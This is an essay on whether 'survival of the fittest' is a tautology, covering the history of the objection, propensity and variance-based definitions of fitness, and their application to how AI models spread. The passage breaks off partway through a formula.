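# Is "Survival of the Fittest" a Tautology When Applied to the Spread of AI?

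## The charge of circularity, and how it reaches claims about AI

"Survival of the fittest" is a popular name for natural selection, the process by which inherited traits become more common because their bearers leave more offspring. According to the tautology objection, the phrase explains nothing because biologists identify the fittest organisms as the ones that survive and multiply, so it means only that "the survivors survive". Biologists and philosophers have argued over the objection since the nineteenth century. It is now also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because some writers describe the spread of AI systems as natural selection.

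Suppose two companies each sell a model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Over a year, model A grows from one million users to five million, while model B shrinks from five million to one million. Someone says that A spread because it was fitter. If "fitter" means that A was cheaper or made fewer mistakes, this is a causal claim that could be wrong. B may have been cheaper and more accurate, and A may have spread only because a phone maker installed it on every handset. But if "fitter" means that A gained more users, the claim only restates the user figures, and nothing else we learned about A or B could count against it.

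*Fitness* is the property that is supposed to explain why some things multiply more than others. The question at issue is what that property is. *Realised fitness* is the number of copies, offspring or users a thing ended up with. The objection is that people who think they are citing fitness are citing realised fitness.

### How old the objection is

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864, after reading *On the Origin of Species*. Two years later Alfred Russel Wallace, who co-discovered natural selection, urged Darwin to adopt the phrase because readers took "selection" to imply that somebody did the selecting. Darwin added it to the fifth edition of the *Origin* in 1869. By "fittest" he meant better suited to the immediate surroundings, and he did not define it by number of offspring. In *Dogma and Doubt*, a paper sympathetic to the critics, Brady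 (1982) grants that cause and effect are distinct in Darwin's own argument, in which the environment acts on organisms much as a breeder does and a difference in offspring results.

The date of the first complaint is uncertain. The philosopher John Wilkins first dated it to 1958, in Evolving Thoughts' *The tautology problem* (2009), but corrected himself twice within two days. Evolving Thoughts' *tautology 1a* (2009) reports that Wallace was already defending natural selection in 1873 against people who called it a "mere truism". Evolving Thoughts' *Tautology 1b* (2009) adds the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1879 that the longer survival of animals born fitter was little better than a truism, and that the interesting question was why they were born fitter. A truism is only an obvious truth, so neither passage quite makes the later charge of circularity, though Butler's comes close.

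The Bishop of Carlisle explicitly made the charge of circularity. In *Darwin's Latest Critics*, an 1890 article in the review *The Nineteenth Century*, the biologist George Romanes quotes his complaint that survival is often the only proof of the fitness meant to explain it, "which is arguing in a circle". Wilkins relied on an 1880 lecture when he concluded that the bishop had not made the charge, and that lecture makes only the milder point that selection eliminates but does not create.

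For decades this remained an occasional remark, until biologists themselves strengthened it. The founders of population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene frequencies change, measured fitness in effect by counting descendants. J. B. S. Haldane conceded in 1935 that "survival of the fittest" was something of a tautology and saw no harm in it. In 1958 the geneticists Sinnott, Dunn and Dobzhansky wrote in their textbook that the fittest individual is simply the one with the most children and grandchildren. They wanted to take a loaded phrase away from political propagandists. A year later the geneticist Michael Lerner called it a "habitual fallacy" to explain any part of evolution by saying that the fittest have the most offspring, since that is a definition. C. H. Waddington went furthest, writing in 1960 that natural selection turns out on closer inspection to be a tautology, though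 in the same passage he praised its enormous power to explain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* gives a practical reason why biologists define fitness by number of offspring, even though this makes the concept look empty and invites the charge of circularity. The natural alternative is to call an organism fitter if its traits better solve the problems it faces in its environment. But nobody knows how to list those problems, which may be as numerous as the features of the environment that affect survival, or how to score an organism's solutions to them. Biologists can count offspring, so the definition they chose makes fitness measurable.

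J. J. C. Smart in 1963 and A. R. Manser in 1965 were among the first philosophers to discuss the charge of circularity. Manser objected that the theory's terms lack clear and independent definitions and that it makes no predictions that could fail. The complaint gained weight from Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. In 1974 he described natural selection as "almost tautological" and as a "metaphysical research programme", a framework that guides research without being testable.

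Four years later, Popper took some of this back. In *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (2010), an excerpt from his 1978 article, he reasoned that a tautology explains nothing, yet Waddington credited the theory with great explanatory power, so something must be wrong with the formulation. He counted himself "among the culprits" and announced a recantation. How much he recanted is disputed. Dolbeault (2024), in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?*, argues that the change was slight. On Dolbeault's reading, Popper now thought the theory was testable if it left out sexual selection (success in winning mates), but that this version was refuted because sexual selection plainly occurs. He still thought the theory was hard to test with sexual selection included. Describing Popper as either a convert or a lasting opponent therefore probably needs qualification.

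The argument reached the wider public through the lawyer Norman Macbeth and the journalist Tom Bethell. *Harper's* magazine published Bethell's "Darwin's Mistake" in February 1976, and Evolving Thoughts' *Tautology 3* (2009) recounts that Macbeth's book *Darwin Retried* (1971) inspired it. The objection is about as old as Darwin's use of Spencer's phrase, but it became standard only after the definitions of 1958 to 1960, and famous in the 1970s.

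Bethell's best argument is that whole animals survive, not parts of them, and that no biologist can add up all the effects of a trait in advance, so fitness can be judged only from the survival figures. His example is a wolf born with stronger legs than the rest of its pack. It outruns them and gets the first bite of food a few times, then dies because the legs overtax its heart. An AI counterpart is a model that writes better code than its rivals but answers so slowly that customers leave.

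The biologist Stephen Jay Gould replied the same year in *Darwin's Untimely Burial*. He argued that some traits are better designs for a given environment by an engineer's standard, whether or not they spread. In his example, woolly mammoths developed shaggy coats after the climate turned cold. Brady accepted the logic but pointed out that the evidence for that order of events was inconclusive. His objection to the example is fair, but it doesn't refute Gould's principle, since an engineer can measure how well a coat insulates without knowing how many mammoths had one. Gould did not show that such measurements are usually enough to predict which animals will leave more offspring, and Bethell's wolf example suggests that they may not be.

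### Three charges that often travel together

Bethell, Manser and the bishop were not all making the same complaint. The literature tends to blur three charges, each with its own target: that the theory is a tautology, that it is a circular argument, and that it cannot be tested. Hunt's *Reconsidering the logical structure of the theory of natural selection* introduces the criticism as the suggestion that the theory "amounts to a tautology or constitutes a circular argument", and questions of testability are usually raised alongside it.

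**Circular explanation.** An explanation is circular if the cause it cites has no content, or no possible evidence, beyond the thing it is meant to explain. In Brady's example, a doctor who tells a patient that an impairment of hearing caused his deafness has said only that deafness caused his deafness. A torn eardrum would be an informative explanation. The fault is in the doctor's explanation, and it doesn't make the science of hearing tautological or any less testable.

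Romanes's reply to the bishop is half right. He argued that if everyone agrees that fitness leads to survival, then survival is legitimate evidence of fitness, and the reasoning may be tautologous but is not circular. Doctors similarly infer measles from a rash and then explain the rash by the measles, but this is legitimate because they could also detect the measles virus with a blood test. Explaining survival by fitness likewise requires a way to detect fitness other than by survival. The most common modern reply to the objection treats fitness as a propensity, a tendency to reproduce that an organism can have even if it never reproduces. This is an attempt to specify what such a test would detect.

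**A tautologous principle.** This version of the charge is aimed at the general statement that the fittest leave the most offspring. If "fittest" means "leaving the most offspring", the statement is a tautology in the relevant sense, because the meanings of its words make it true. Explanations of particular cases can still hold. In the industrial districts of nineteenth-century England, for example, dark moths largely replaced pale ones, and the usual explanation is that birds found pale moths more easily on blackened bark. An investigator can compare how visible the two forms are to birds without knowing which form left more descendants. The explanation could have been false, and it does not use the general principle, so it is unaffected if the principle is empty.

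**Untestability.** A claim is untestable if no possible observation would count against it. Every tautology is untestable, but not every untestable claim is a tautology. Popper gave an example in 1974. Suppose explorers find that life on Mars consists of exactly three species of bacteria. A Darwinian would say that only these three were well enough adapted to survive, and would give the same kind of explanation if there were one species or none. The claim that natural selection leads to a great variety of living forms is not true by definition, but its proviso ("under favourable conditions") is so loose that no finding could count against it. As Dolbeault stresses, Popper still accepted that claims about which species descend from which are testable.

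Brady suspected that most critics who said "tautology" meant "untestable", and the record mostly supports him. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A circular explanation needs a cause that can be identified separately from its effect. A tautologous principle may need no remedy, provided nobody offers it as an explanation. An untestable claim needs conditions narrow enough that some result would contradict it.

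Claims about AI can face all of these objections. "Model A spread because it was fitter" may be circular, "the fittest models spread" may be a tautology, and "selection will shape the AI systems of the future" may be compatible with every possible future.

### Lewontin's conditions and AI models

Applying the vocabulary of selection to AI is not just a loose metaphor. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection, and none of them mentions genes:

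1. *Variation*: individuals in the population differ in their traits.
2. *Differential fitness*: individuals with different traits leave different numbers of offspring.
3. *Heredity*: offspring resemble their parents.

The conditions do not quite guarantee change. If taller animals have slightly more offspring, but those offspring tend to be slightly shorter than their parents, the two effects can cancel and average height can stay the same. Still, the list is popular well beyond biology as a rough test of whether selection could operate.

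Applying the charge of circularity to AI requires a few terms. Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers (often many billions) that determine what the model produces from a given input. Copying the weights copies the model. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights so that others can download, run and alter them. Other developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and it produces a new model that resembles the old one. A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, typically a short word or part of a longer one. Companies meter and bill use in tokens, so the number of tokens a model processes is one measure of its spread. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models, often before the public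 has used them.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gives the fullest application of Lewontin's list to such systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), as part of a larger argument that selection will favour selfish AIs. He finds variation in the goals, knowledge and planning ability that AI agents could have. He renames heredity "retention" and finds it nearly everywhere: developers customise earlier versions, AI systems may imitate one another, and even a model trained from scratch usually inherits its architecture and data from predecessors that worked well. On his account, one version need only resemble the next, not copy it exactly. The remaining condition, differential fitness, also seems to be met, since people download and fine-tune some models thousands of times and drop others within months.

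The circularity arises from the condition of differential fitness. Hendrycks states this condition as "different variants have different propagation rates" and explicitly defines an AI system's fitness as its degree of propagation. This is harmless as a testable condition, since a count of copies or users could in principle come out the same for every model. But under this definition, any difference in spread is a difference in fitness, whatever caused it. Suppose a developer releases the same weights under two names and only one name catches on. The two releases then differ in fitness, even though the models have identical traits. Explaining the popular release's spread by its greater fitness would be circular, because fitness here just means spread.

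Hendrycks's lecture slides of the same title instead say that some models' traits will make them fitter than others, and that models will differ in fitness "and thus rate of adoption". The "thus" makes adoption a consequence of fitness, so the same argument cannot also use "fitness" to mean adoption. The paper often uses the causal meaning, for instance in its prediction that more accurate, efficient and adaptable agents will propagate further. One can measure accuracy and efficiency without counting users.

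The paper's best illustration, the history of web browsers, also uses the causal meaning. Hendrycks attributes the growth in Google Chrome's users to features such as video support, tabbed browsing, pop-up blocking and extensions. Microsoft's Internet Explorer displayed more and more websites wrongly, gained a reputation for being slow and insecure, and lost its users. This explanation is not circular, because a tester can check whether a browser blocks pop-ups or breaks a page without knowing how many people use it. Bethell could still have objected that Hendrycks picked out these features after everyone knew which browser had won, and that, by Hendrycks's own account, Internet Explorer had long held its place partly because Microsoft made some websites depend on it and stopped users from removing it. To meet that objection, someone would have had to name the decisive features and predict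 their effect while Internet Explorer was still ahead.

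## Fitness as a propensity

To call a browser or a butterfly fitter before it has outcompeted its rivals, we need a definition of "fitter" that does not depend on the result. The philosopher Robert Brandon proposed one in *Adaptation and Evolutionary Theory* (1978), and Susan Mills and John Beatty did so independently in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979). On this *propensity interpretation*, an organism's fitness is its propensity to survive and reproduce in a specified environment. A propensity is a probabilistic tendency to produce certain outcomes in given conditions. For example, a fair coin has a propensity of one half to land heads when tossed, even if nobody ever tosses it.

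### Twins and butterflies

Mills and Beatty first argued that fitness cannot be realised fitness. They took a case from the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which identical twins stand together in a forest. Lightning kills one before it has reproduced, and the other goes on to have offspring. If fitness is the number of offspring, the survivor was far fitter than its twin. But nothing about the two animals accounts for the difference, so the definition has turned a difference in luck into a difference in fitness. (Scriven's own version had a bomb or a falling tree, as Sober (2019), in *Fitness and the Twins*, points out.)

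Their second case is more awkward for the definition of fitness as the number of offspring. Two butterflies are alike except that one has markings that hide it from the species' main predator, while the other is conspicuous. Suppose the conspicuous butterfly happens to leave more offspring. This definition makes it the fitter of the two, but makes them equally fit until they bred, since neither had any offspring yet. Under this definition, a biologist who thinks camouflage was an advantage but chance overrode it cannot express that view in terms of fitness.

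Fitness is hard to equate with the helpful traits themselves, such as camouflage, speed or thick fur, because different organisms survive by different means. *Fitness and Explanation* (Cooper, 1988) repeats Sober's example that it would be surprising if the fitness of a cockroach and that of a zebra had the same physical basis. The value of a trait also depends on the surroundings. The dark moths' wings, for example, would have exposed them on clean bark. A list of the helpful traits of every organism in every environment would be enormous, and its entries would have nothing in common except that each helps its bearer to survive and reproduce in that environment.

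Defining fitness as a disposition avoids both problems. The twin killed by lightning could still have had a strong tendency to reproduce, and the camouflaged butterfly can be fitter than a rival that outbred it. A zebra and a cockroach can also be equally fit through quite different traits, much as a rubber band and a steel spring can be equally elastic.

### Expected offspring

Mills and Beatty defined the fitness of an individual organism in an environment as the number of descendants we should expect it to leave there. They defined the fitness of a type, such as all the camouflaged butterflies, as the average fitness of its members in that environment. A type's *relative fitness* is its fitness divided by that of the fittest type present.

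"Expected" has its mathematical sense here. Multiply each possible number of offspring by its probability, and add up the results. Brandon, who called the property "adaptedness", wrote this for an organism $O$ in an environment $E$ as

$$A(O,E) = \sum_i P(Q_i)\,Q_i$$

where each $Q_i$ is a possible number of offspring and $P(Q_i)$ is the probability that $O$ leaves that number in $E$. Later authors corrected the average for variance, the spread of possible outcomes around it, but the simple version is enough to show how the proposal works. Here are some invented probabilities for the two butterflies:

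| Offspring | Camouflaged | Conspicuous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The camouflaged butterfly's fitness is (0.3 × 0) + (0.4 × 2) + (0.3 × 4) = 2. The conspicuous butterfly's fitness, calculated the same way, is 1, so its relative fitness is one half. If their fates are independent, the conspicuous butterfly still has a 16% chance of leaving more offspring than the camouflaged one, and a 33% chance of leaving the same number. Luck is much less likely to decide the outcome between large groups. With a hundred butterflies of each type, the chance that the conspicuous ones leave more offspring in total is well under one in ten thousand.

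Mills and Beatty used these definitions to reconstruct what a selection explanation asserts. They followed the philosopher Carl Hempel, for whom explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular facts, either with certainty or with high probability. In outline, and for the simplest case, the reconstruction is:

1. If one type is fitter than another in an environment, offspring resemble their parents, the population is large and nothing else interferes, then the fitter type will very probably increase its share of the population.
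2. In this wood, camouflaged butterflies are fitter than conspicuous ones.
3. Therefore, very probably, the camouflaged butterflies' share will increase.

The second premise is about the butterflies' chances, and the conclusion is about what happens to them. Bad luck could make the conclusion false while the premise stayed true, so the premise does not just restate the conclusion. The first premise, however, follows more or less from the definition of fitness and the mathematics of probability. *Fitness As a Function* (Byerly 1986) reports that Brandon conceded this about his own version of the principle, which he said had no biological content. So the propensity interpretation defends particular explanations at most, and the general principle remains about as empty as the critics had said.

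### How far fitness resembles solubility

Mills and Beatty compared fitness to solubility. A sugar lump in a dry cupboard is soluble even though it is not dissolving, so "the soluble lump is dissolving" is a factual claim, and it is false while the lump stays in the cupboard. "The fitter butterfly left more offspring" is also a factual claim, because the fitter butterfly might not have left more.

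The comparison works on this point, but fitness differs from solubility in other ways. Sugar reliably dissolves in enough water, whereas a fit animal may leave no young at all. In *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, Pence and Ramsey (2013) use glass as a closer comparison, since a sturdy glass tends to break less often than a fragile one. A sugar lump can also sit for years before anything triggers its solubility, while an animal's fitness is being realised all the time. Pence recalls that Brandon himself once wondered aloud about a disposition that is constantly being realised.

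Sober finds a more serious difference. Whether a lump of sugar is soluble in water does not depend on where it is, but an animal's fitness depends on its actual environment. If one twin had stood on a mountain top and the other at its foot, we might well conclude that the first was in a more dangerous place and was less fit there. Even side by side, the twins were in slightly different places, and perhaps they had slightly different chances of being struck by the lightning. Sober thinks there is no uniquely correct answer to whether their environments were the same, so evolutionary theory does not require us to accept that they were equally fit.

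An individual's fitness is also hard to measure. A chemist can test a substance's solubility on many lumps, but a particular animal lives only once, and estimating its fitness from that one life is like estimating a coin's bias from a single toss. Sober concludes that the theory is about the fitness of traits, which many individuals share. If we toss a thousand different coins once each, the share of heads is a good estimate of their average bias (with a standard deviation of at most 0.016), even if no two coins have the same bias. In the same way, biologists can estimate the average fitness of pale moths on dark trees without knowing the fitness of any one moth.

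Sober still agrees with Mills and Beatty that fitness is not the number of offspring, and he has an argument for this that doesn't need the twins. Even when two traits are equally fit, the bearers of one can by chance leave more offspring on average than the bearers of the other. So a trait's fitness cannot be the average number of offspring its bearers actually leave. Pence and Ramsey disagree with him about which kind of fitness is basic, since they treat the fitness of a trait as derived from the fitness of individuals. I think Sober is right, at least, that a claim about one individual's fitness is usually impossible to check, even if it is meaningful.

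### The sleep-inducing power of opium

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate for a medical degree is asked why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it has a sleep-inducing power, and the examiners applaud, though he has only renamed the fact he was supposed to explain. The explanation "The camouflaged butterflies left more offspring because they had a propensity to leave more offspring" seems to have the same flaw.

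Byerly presses this objection, writing that a propensity to dissolve "hardly explains dissolving in any interesting sense" and at best points to an explanation. He adds that the tautology problem would be essentially the same in a world without chance, where an animal's genes and environment fixed the exact number of its offspring. Distinguishing the tendency from the result lets us say that an animal was unlucky, but doesn't explain why it had the tendency. Cooper has a related worry about a rare variant that was likely to take over a population but died out. It is hard to see how its propensity to take over caused or explained its extinction.

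The usual reply is that the disposition rests on physical traits, which investigators can study separately. Opium puts people to sleep because it contains morphine, which acts on particular receptors in the nervous system, and a chemist can identify morphine in a sample without giving it to anybody. The candidate's answer was true, but it only labeled something that nobody had yet found. For the butterflies, the corresponding trait is camouflage, which an experimenter can measure separately from the number of offspring, as with the moths.

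The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg described this relation in 1978 by saying that fitness *supervenes* on the physical properties of organisms and their environments. One property supervenes on others if it cannot differ unless they differ too. Two organisms with exactly the same traits and environment must therefore be equally fit, although organisms with different traits may be equally fit too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats supervenience as part of a full answer to the tautology charge. The term "magnetic" can legitimately explain things even though we define it by its causes and effects, because the structure of the metal underlies it, and the same can be true of "fit".

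Cooper's position is more cautious, and I think it is better. He holds that a disposition explains an outcome only to the extent that we understand the disposition's underlying basis. If we cite only the propensity, we learn that the result was not a fluke and would probably recur. To explain why the camouflaged butterflies did better, we also need to say that birds had more trouble spotting them.

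Rosenberg himself later used supervenience to argue against the propensity interpretation. He asked in what sense a zebra and a cockroach share a property if they can be equally fit with no relevant physical trait in common. He and the biologist Mary Williams concluded that "fitness" defined this way is only a placeholder, to be filled in differently in each case, and that no manageable laws connect physical traits in general to fitness. Brandon and Beatty largely accepted this description, but replied that the biological content lies in the particular applications, which can explain without being instances of a law. *New Ways to Look at Fitness* (1994) is closer to Rosenberg's position. It argues that supervenient concepts of fitness at best reveal patterns among many separate explanations, and that some interpretations of the propensity concept bring back the circularity the concept was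 meant to remove.

The disagreement is mostly about generality. An explanation can use fitness as a placeholder without being circular, but only if someone specifies the trait it stands for in each case, such as camouflage or tougher teeth.

### Solving the environment's problems

A rival approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, defines fitness by how well an organism's traits solve the "design problems" of its environment. For Gould's mammoths, the problem was the cold, and a shaggy coat was a good solution. This definition seems to avoid circularity because it does not mention offspring.

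It is difficult to decide what counts as a design problem. Environments do not literally set problems, and if we suppose that they do, the encyclopedia argues, every problem is part of the overall task of leaving more descendants. A peacock's tail is a poor solution to the problem of escaping from tigers but a good one for attracting mates. Biologists count attracting mates as a design problem because it affects the number of offspring. They don't count being pleasant for humans to look at because, in the wild, it mostly has no such effect.

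This is not yet circular, because a biologist can study how a tail affects a peahen's choice without knowing how many chicks hatch over the peacock's lifetime. Circularity becomes a risk when she combines the scores for different problems. The tail slows the peacock somewhat but gains it some mates, so to decide whether it is a better solution overall, she has to weigh speed against mates. Tom Bethell's example of a wolf with strong legs and an overtaxed heart presents the same difficulty. The obvious common measure is offspring. If she sets the weights by looking at which peacocks left more chicks, then "solved its problems better" just means "left more chicks", which is the definition she wanted to avoid. If she sets them from what she knows about predators and mating, she is estimating expected offspring, and fitness is a propensity after all. So I doubt that design problems offer an independent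 third option, though a score for a single, well-defined problem can still be useful evidence.

### A cause or a statistical summary?

Mills and Beatty thought of propensities as causes, so they wanted a difference in fitness to explain a difference in offspring. Matthen and Ariew reject this in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection* (2002), where they argue that "fitness" has two meanings. *Vernacular fitness* is an organism's overall competitive advantage, arising from its heritable traits. *Predictive fitness* is the number in the equations of population genetics that gives the expected rate at which a gene or trait will increase. They compare predictive fitness to the expected return on an investment, which does not make the investment grow because it is simply an estimate of its future growth. In their view, calling it a propensity hardly helps, because the profits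 and dividends that explain an investment's propensity to grow already explain its growth.

Their main target was Sober's older suggestion that selection and drift (change due to chance rather than differences in fitness) act on a population like separate forces in Newton's mechanics. Suppose you toss a fair coin four times. You may get two heads, or four, which has a probability of 1 in 16. The same coin and the same way of tossing explain both results, and no extra force called "chance" pushed the coin towards heads in the second case. Likewise, if the fitter of two traits takes over one population and the less fit trait takes over another just like it, the second outcome need not have an additional cause.

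Matthen and Ariew apply this to individual deaths as well. Suppose one animal has better eyesight than another. In one scenario, the animal with bad eyesight falls off a cliff because of it. In the other, lightning kills the animal with good eyesight. Matthen and Ariew think it is a mistake to credit the first death to selection and the second to drift, because the theory leaves out the details of single events so that biologists can find what affects the probabilities. Sober still thinks that fitness differences explain changes in populations, but he has come to a similar view of luck. Every life includes some good or bad luck, so a biologist who set aside the lucky and unlucky organisms would have no data left.

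Others defend the causal view. Millstein (2012), in *Probability in Biology*, argues that fitness is a causal concept, most clearly in populations, where differences in fitness cause differences in reproductive success. Pence and Ramsey object that if selection and drift are only statistical descriptions of outcomes, they are hard to tell apart. They also think that much of the appeal of the statistical view comes from counterexamples to the propensity interpretation. For example, a mutation that makes all of a fruit fly's offspring sterile doesn't change its expected number of offspring, but prevents it from having grandchildren. This is a problem for Brandon's formula, which counts only offspring, but not for the idea that fitness is a propensity of some kind.

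The comparison with investments is persuasive about the number in the equations, but less so as a reason to exclude causes from the subject. Profits do make investments grow, and nobody in the dispute denies that bad eyesight sent the animal over the cliff. Which view is right matters less to the charge of circularity than one might expect. "It spread because it was fitter" is a true but not very informative explanation on the causal view, and not a causal explanation at all on the statistical view. On both views, the informative explanation is the specific cause, such as the animal's bad eyesight.

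### Two identical models, one of them promoted

A similar case to the twins can arise with AI models. Suppose a developer releases the same weights under two names, Alder and Birch, at the same price and under the same licence. A large platform wants a default model for its writing app, cannot tell the two apart in tests, and picks Alder by tossing a coin. A year later Alder has ten million users and Birch has two hundred thousand.

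Alder's realised fitness is fifty times Birch's. On the propensity interpretation, the two were equally fit before the toss, and Alder was lucky, like the surviving twin. Each had an even chance of getting ten million users or two hundred thousand, so the expected number for each was 5.1 million.

Alder has been fitter since the toss, because a model that millions of people see every day has better prospects than one they don't see, but this is fitness in a different environment. A propensity always belongs to a thing in specified conditions. For an AI system these are its *selection environment*, the buyers, prices, rules, rivals and technical conditions that determine which systems gain or lose use. Alder and Birch have the same expected spread in a market where a platform is about to choose between them at random, but Alder's is higher once it is the default. Alder's spread in both markets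 came from the toss and the default position it won, not from being the better model. Sober's doubt about whether the twins shared an environment applies here too, and anyone who calls Alder fitter has to specify which market they mean.

Promotion is not always luck, however. Byerly counts a cause as accidental if it is random with respect to the differences under selection, as the coin toss was. Suppose instead that the platform had compared two different models and promoted the faster one. Speed would then have raised a model's expected spread in any market with such a platform, by winning it promotion. An observer could not distinguish this case from the coin toss using the user figures alone. She would need to know how the platform chose, or to check across many promotions whether faster models won more often than slower ones.

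## Turning a propensity into a number: averages, variance and long-run growth

A propensity to reproduce is a set of probabilities, and Brandon, Mills and Beatty reduced it to one number, the expected number of offspring. This was the natural place to start, because if a thousand butterflies have the same probabilities and their fates are independent, the average number of offspring they leave will probably be close to the expected number.

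Reducing a propensity to an average loses information, though. Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2020), in *Taming fitness*, point out that a fair die has the same expected score, 3.5, as a loaded die that lands only on one or six, equally often. Losing this information can be serious when the numbers are offspring, because each generation multiplies the numbers of the one before.

### Two types with the same average

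In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Brandon's 1990 book *Adaptation and Environment*, type A leaves 2 offspring every generation, while type B alternates between 1 and 3. Both average 2. Suppose that each type starts with one individual, that parents die after breeding, and that offspring take after their parents:

| Generation | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
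| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 6 | 64 | 27 |
| 8 | 256 | 81 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 243 |

Over each pair of generations, A multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and B by 1 × 3 = 3. The right average for repeated multiplication is the *geometric mean*, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. B's geometric mean is √3, or about 1.73, and a type that multiplied by √3 every generation would also reach 243 after ten. The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. When the swings are modest, it is lower by roughly the variance divided by twice the mean. B has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, so this rule gives 2 − 1/4 = 1.75, which is close to 1.73.

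Now suppose that a coin toss each generation determines whether all the B individuals leave 1 offspring each or all leave 3. The expected number of B individuals after ten generations is 1,024, the same as for A. Yet there is an 83% chance that B will have fewer than A, and after a hundred generations the chance is 99.7%. B's average is as high as A's only because of a few very lucky runs, since ten 3s in a row would produce 59,049 individuals.

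Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, gives a more extreme case. A population of ten has an even chance each year of tripling or dying out. After three years its expected size is 33.75, but there is a seven in eight chance that it has died out. Sober also repeats a less extreme example from Lewontin and the ecologist Dan Cohen, in which a population grows by 10% in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 70% in the other. Its expected size rises by 2% a year, but its geometric mean growth factor is about 0.97, so in the long run it will almost certainly die out. In self-reinforcing markets, a few large successes can similarly raise the average well above the typical outcome.

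### Shared luck and separate luck

In the 1970s the biologist John Gillespie worked out how variance affects selection, and he distinguished two kinds. *Between-generation variance* arises when a whole type has a good or bad year together, as when a drought hits every plant with shallow roots. The geometric mean is then the appropriate measure. *Within-generation variance* arises when each individual has its own luck. Good and bad luck largely cancel out across a big population, so the penalty is much smaller. Gillespie's approximation for fitness in this case is

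$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

where $\mu$ is the expected number of offspring, $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $N$ is the size of the whole population.

His example is a bird with ten eggs, in a place where each nest has a one in ten chance of escaping predators. With all her eggs in one nest, she has a 10% chance of ten offspring and a 90% chance of none. With five eggs in each of two nests, she has an 81% chance of none, an 18% chance of five and a 1% chance of ten. The expected number is 1 either way, but the variance is 9 with one nest and 4.5 with two. In a population of 100, Gillespie's formula gives fitnesses of 0.91 and 0.955. In a population of 10,000 the difference almost vanishes. Shpak notes in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number* that a type with both a higher mean and a higher variance than its rival may therefore win in a large population and lose in a small one.

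It is strange that this formula includes population size. Sober imagines four cows in a large pasture that have no effect on one another. Two always have two calves, and the other two each toss a coin to decide whether to have one or three. All four have the same expected number of calves, but the coin-tossers' expected share of the next generation is just over 48%, not 50%. This is because their share rises by ten percentage points if both have three calves (six out of ten) but falls by almost seventeen if both have one (two out of six). The imbalance would be smaller in a larger herd, although no cow's breeding depends on the herd's size. Sober concluded that when fitness has to reflect this kind of variance, it is not a propensity of the organism. Philosophers who regard fitness as only a statistical summary have emphasized the same point.

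Grant Ramsey replies in a forthcoming paper, *Much Ado About 'N'othing*, that they confused numbers with shares. If you add one dime and one penny a day to a jar of mostly pennies, the dimes' share rises even though they are not multiplying any faster than the pennies. On his view, Gillespie's correction turns fitness into a forecast of shares and is not part of fitness itself. Sober had already said that his argument depends on requiring fitness to predict shares. The two agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what "fitness" should cover. Ramsey's answer works well when the cows have room to spare. It is less convincing where space is scarce. If the pasture can support only four animals, a type's number is four times its share, so a lower expected share means a lower expected number.

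Ramsey also denies that variance lowers fitness when all members of a type have good and bad generations together. He argues that a type that always doubles should be compared with one that multiplies by 1 or 4, not by 1 or 3, because the geometric mean of 1 and 4 is 2. Over ten generations, five good and five bad, the variable type grows 1,024-fold, just as the steady type does. He is right, but he concedes the original criticism. The variable type's expected number of offspring is 2.5, compared with 2 for the steady type, so if it is no fitter, fitness is not the expected number of offspring.

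### A definition with a blank in it

In 1989 Beatty and Susan Finsen (formerly Susan Mills) returned to the definition they had proposed ten years earlier, this time as critics. Among other problems, they pointed out that fitness can depend on skew, the lopsidedness of a distribution. Here are three invented types, each with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, whose members share their luck:

| Type | Offspring per individual | Geometric mean |
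|---|---|---|
| Rare bonanzas | 1.5 (probability 0.8) or 4 (0.2) | 1.83 |
| Even swings | 1 (0.5) or 3 (0.5) | 1.73 |
| Rare disasters | 2.5 (0.8) or 0 (0.2) | 0 |

The type with rare disasters dies out the first time one happens, so mean and variance are not enough to rank the three. Selection also sometimes favours higher variance when average fitness is low, as work cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows.

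Brandon's 1990 definition left room for such complications:

$$A^*(O,E) = \sum_i P(Q_i)\,Q_i - f(E,\sigma^2)$$

The sum is Brandon's original formula for expected offspring. The new term, $f$, is some function of the environment and the variance, and he says that a biologist can specify it only after examining each case. It would be $\sigma^2/N$ for the cows and about 0.27, the difference between 2 and 1.73, for type B.

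The encyclopedia objects that this is not a definition. Each way of filling in the blank gives a method of measuring fitness in one kind of case, but a collection of methods does not explain what they all measure. The collection may also be endless, since every reproductive strategy invites counter-strategies that can make another factor relevant. Worse, filling in the blank often assumes what the theory of natural selection is supposed to explain, which again risks making the theory trivial. Pence and Ramsey similarly complain that Brandon has replaced one equation with an infinite list of alternatives.

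The objection is strong against Brandon's formula as a general definition, but leaving a term unspecified is not necessarily a fault. Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration also leaves the force to be specified, with one rule for springs and another for gravity. Physicists can find those rules without first looking at where the object went, and Brandon's formula would be just as acceptable if biologists could specify $f$ without first looking at which type won.

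### Growth over every possible line of descent

Pence and Ramsey tried to remove the blank altogether. Their 2013 formula for the fitness of an individual is

$$F = e^{g}, \quad\text{where}\quad g = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\int_{\Omega}\ln\phi(\omega,t)\,\Pr(\omega)\,d\omega$$

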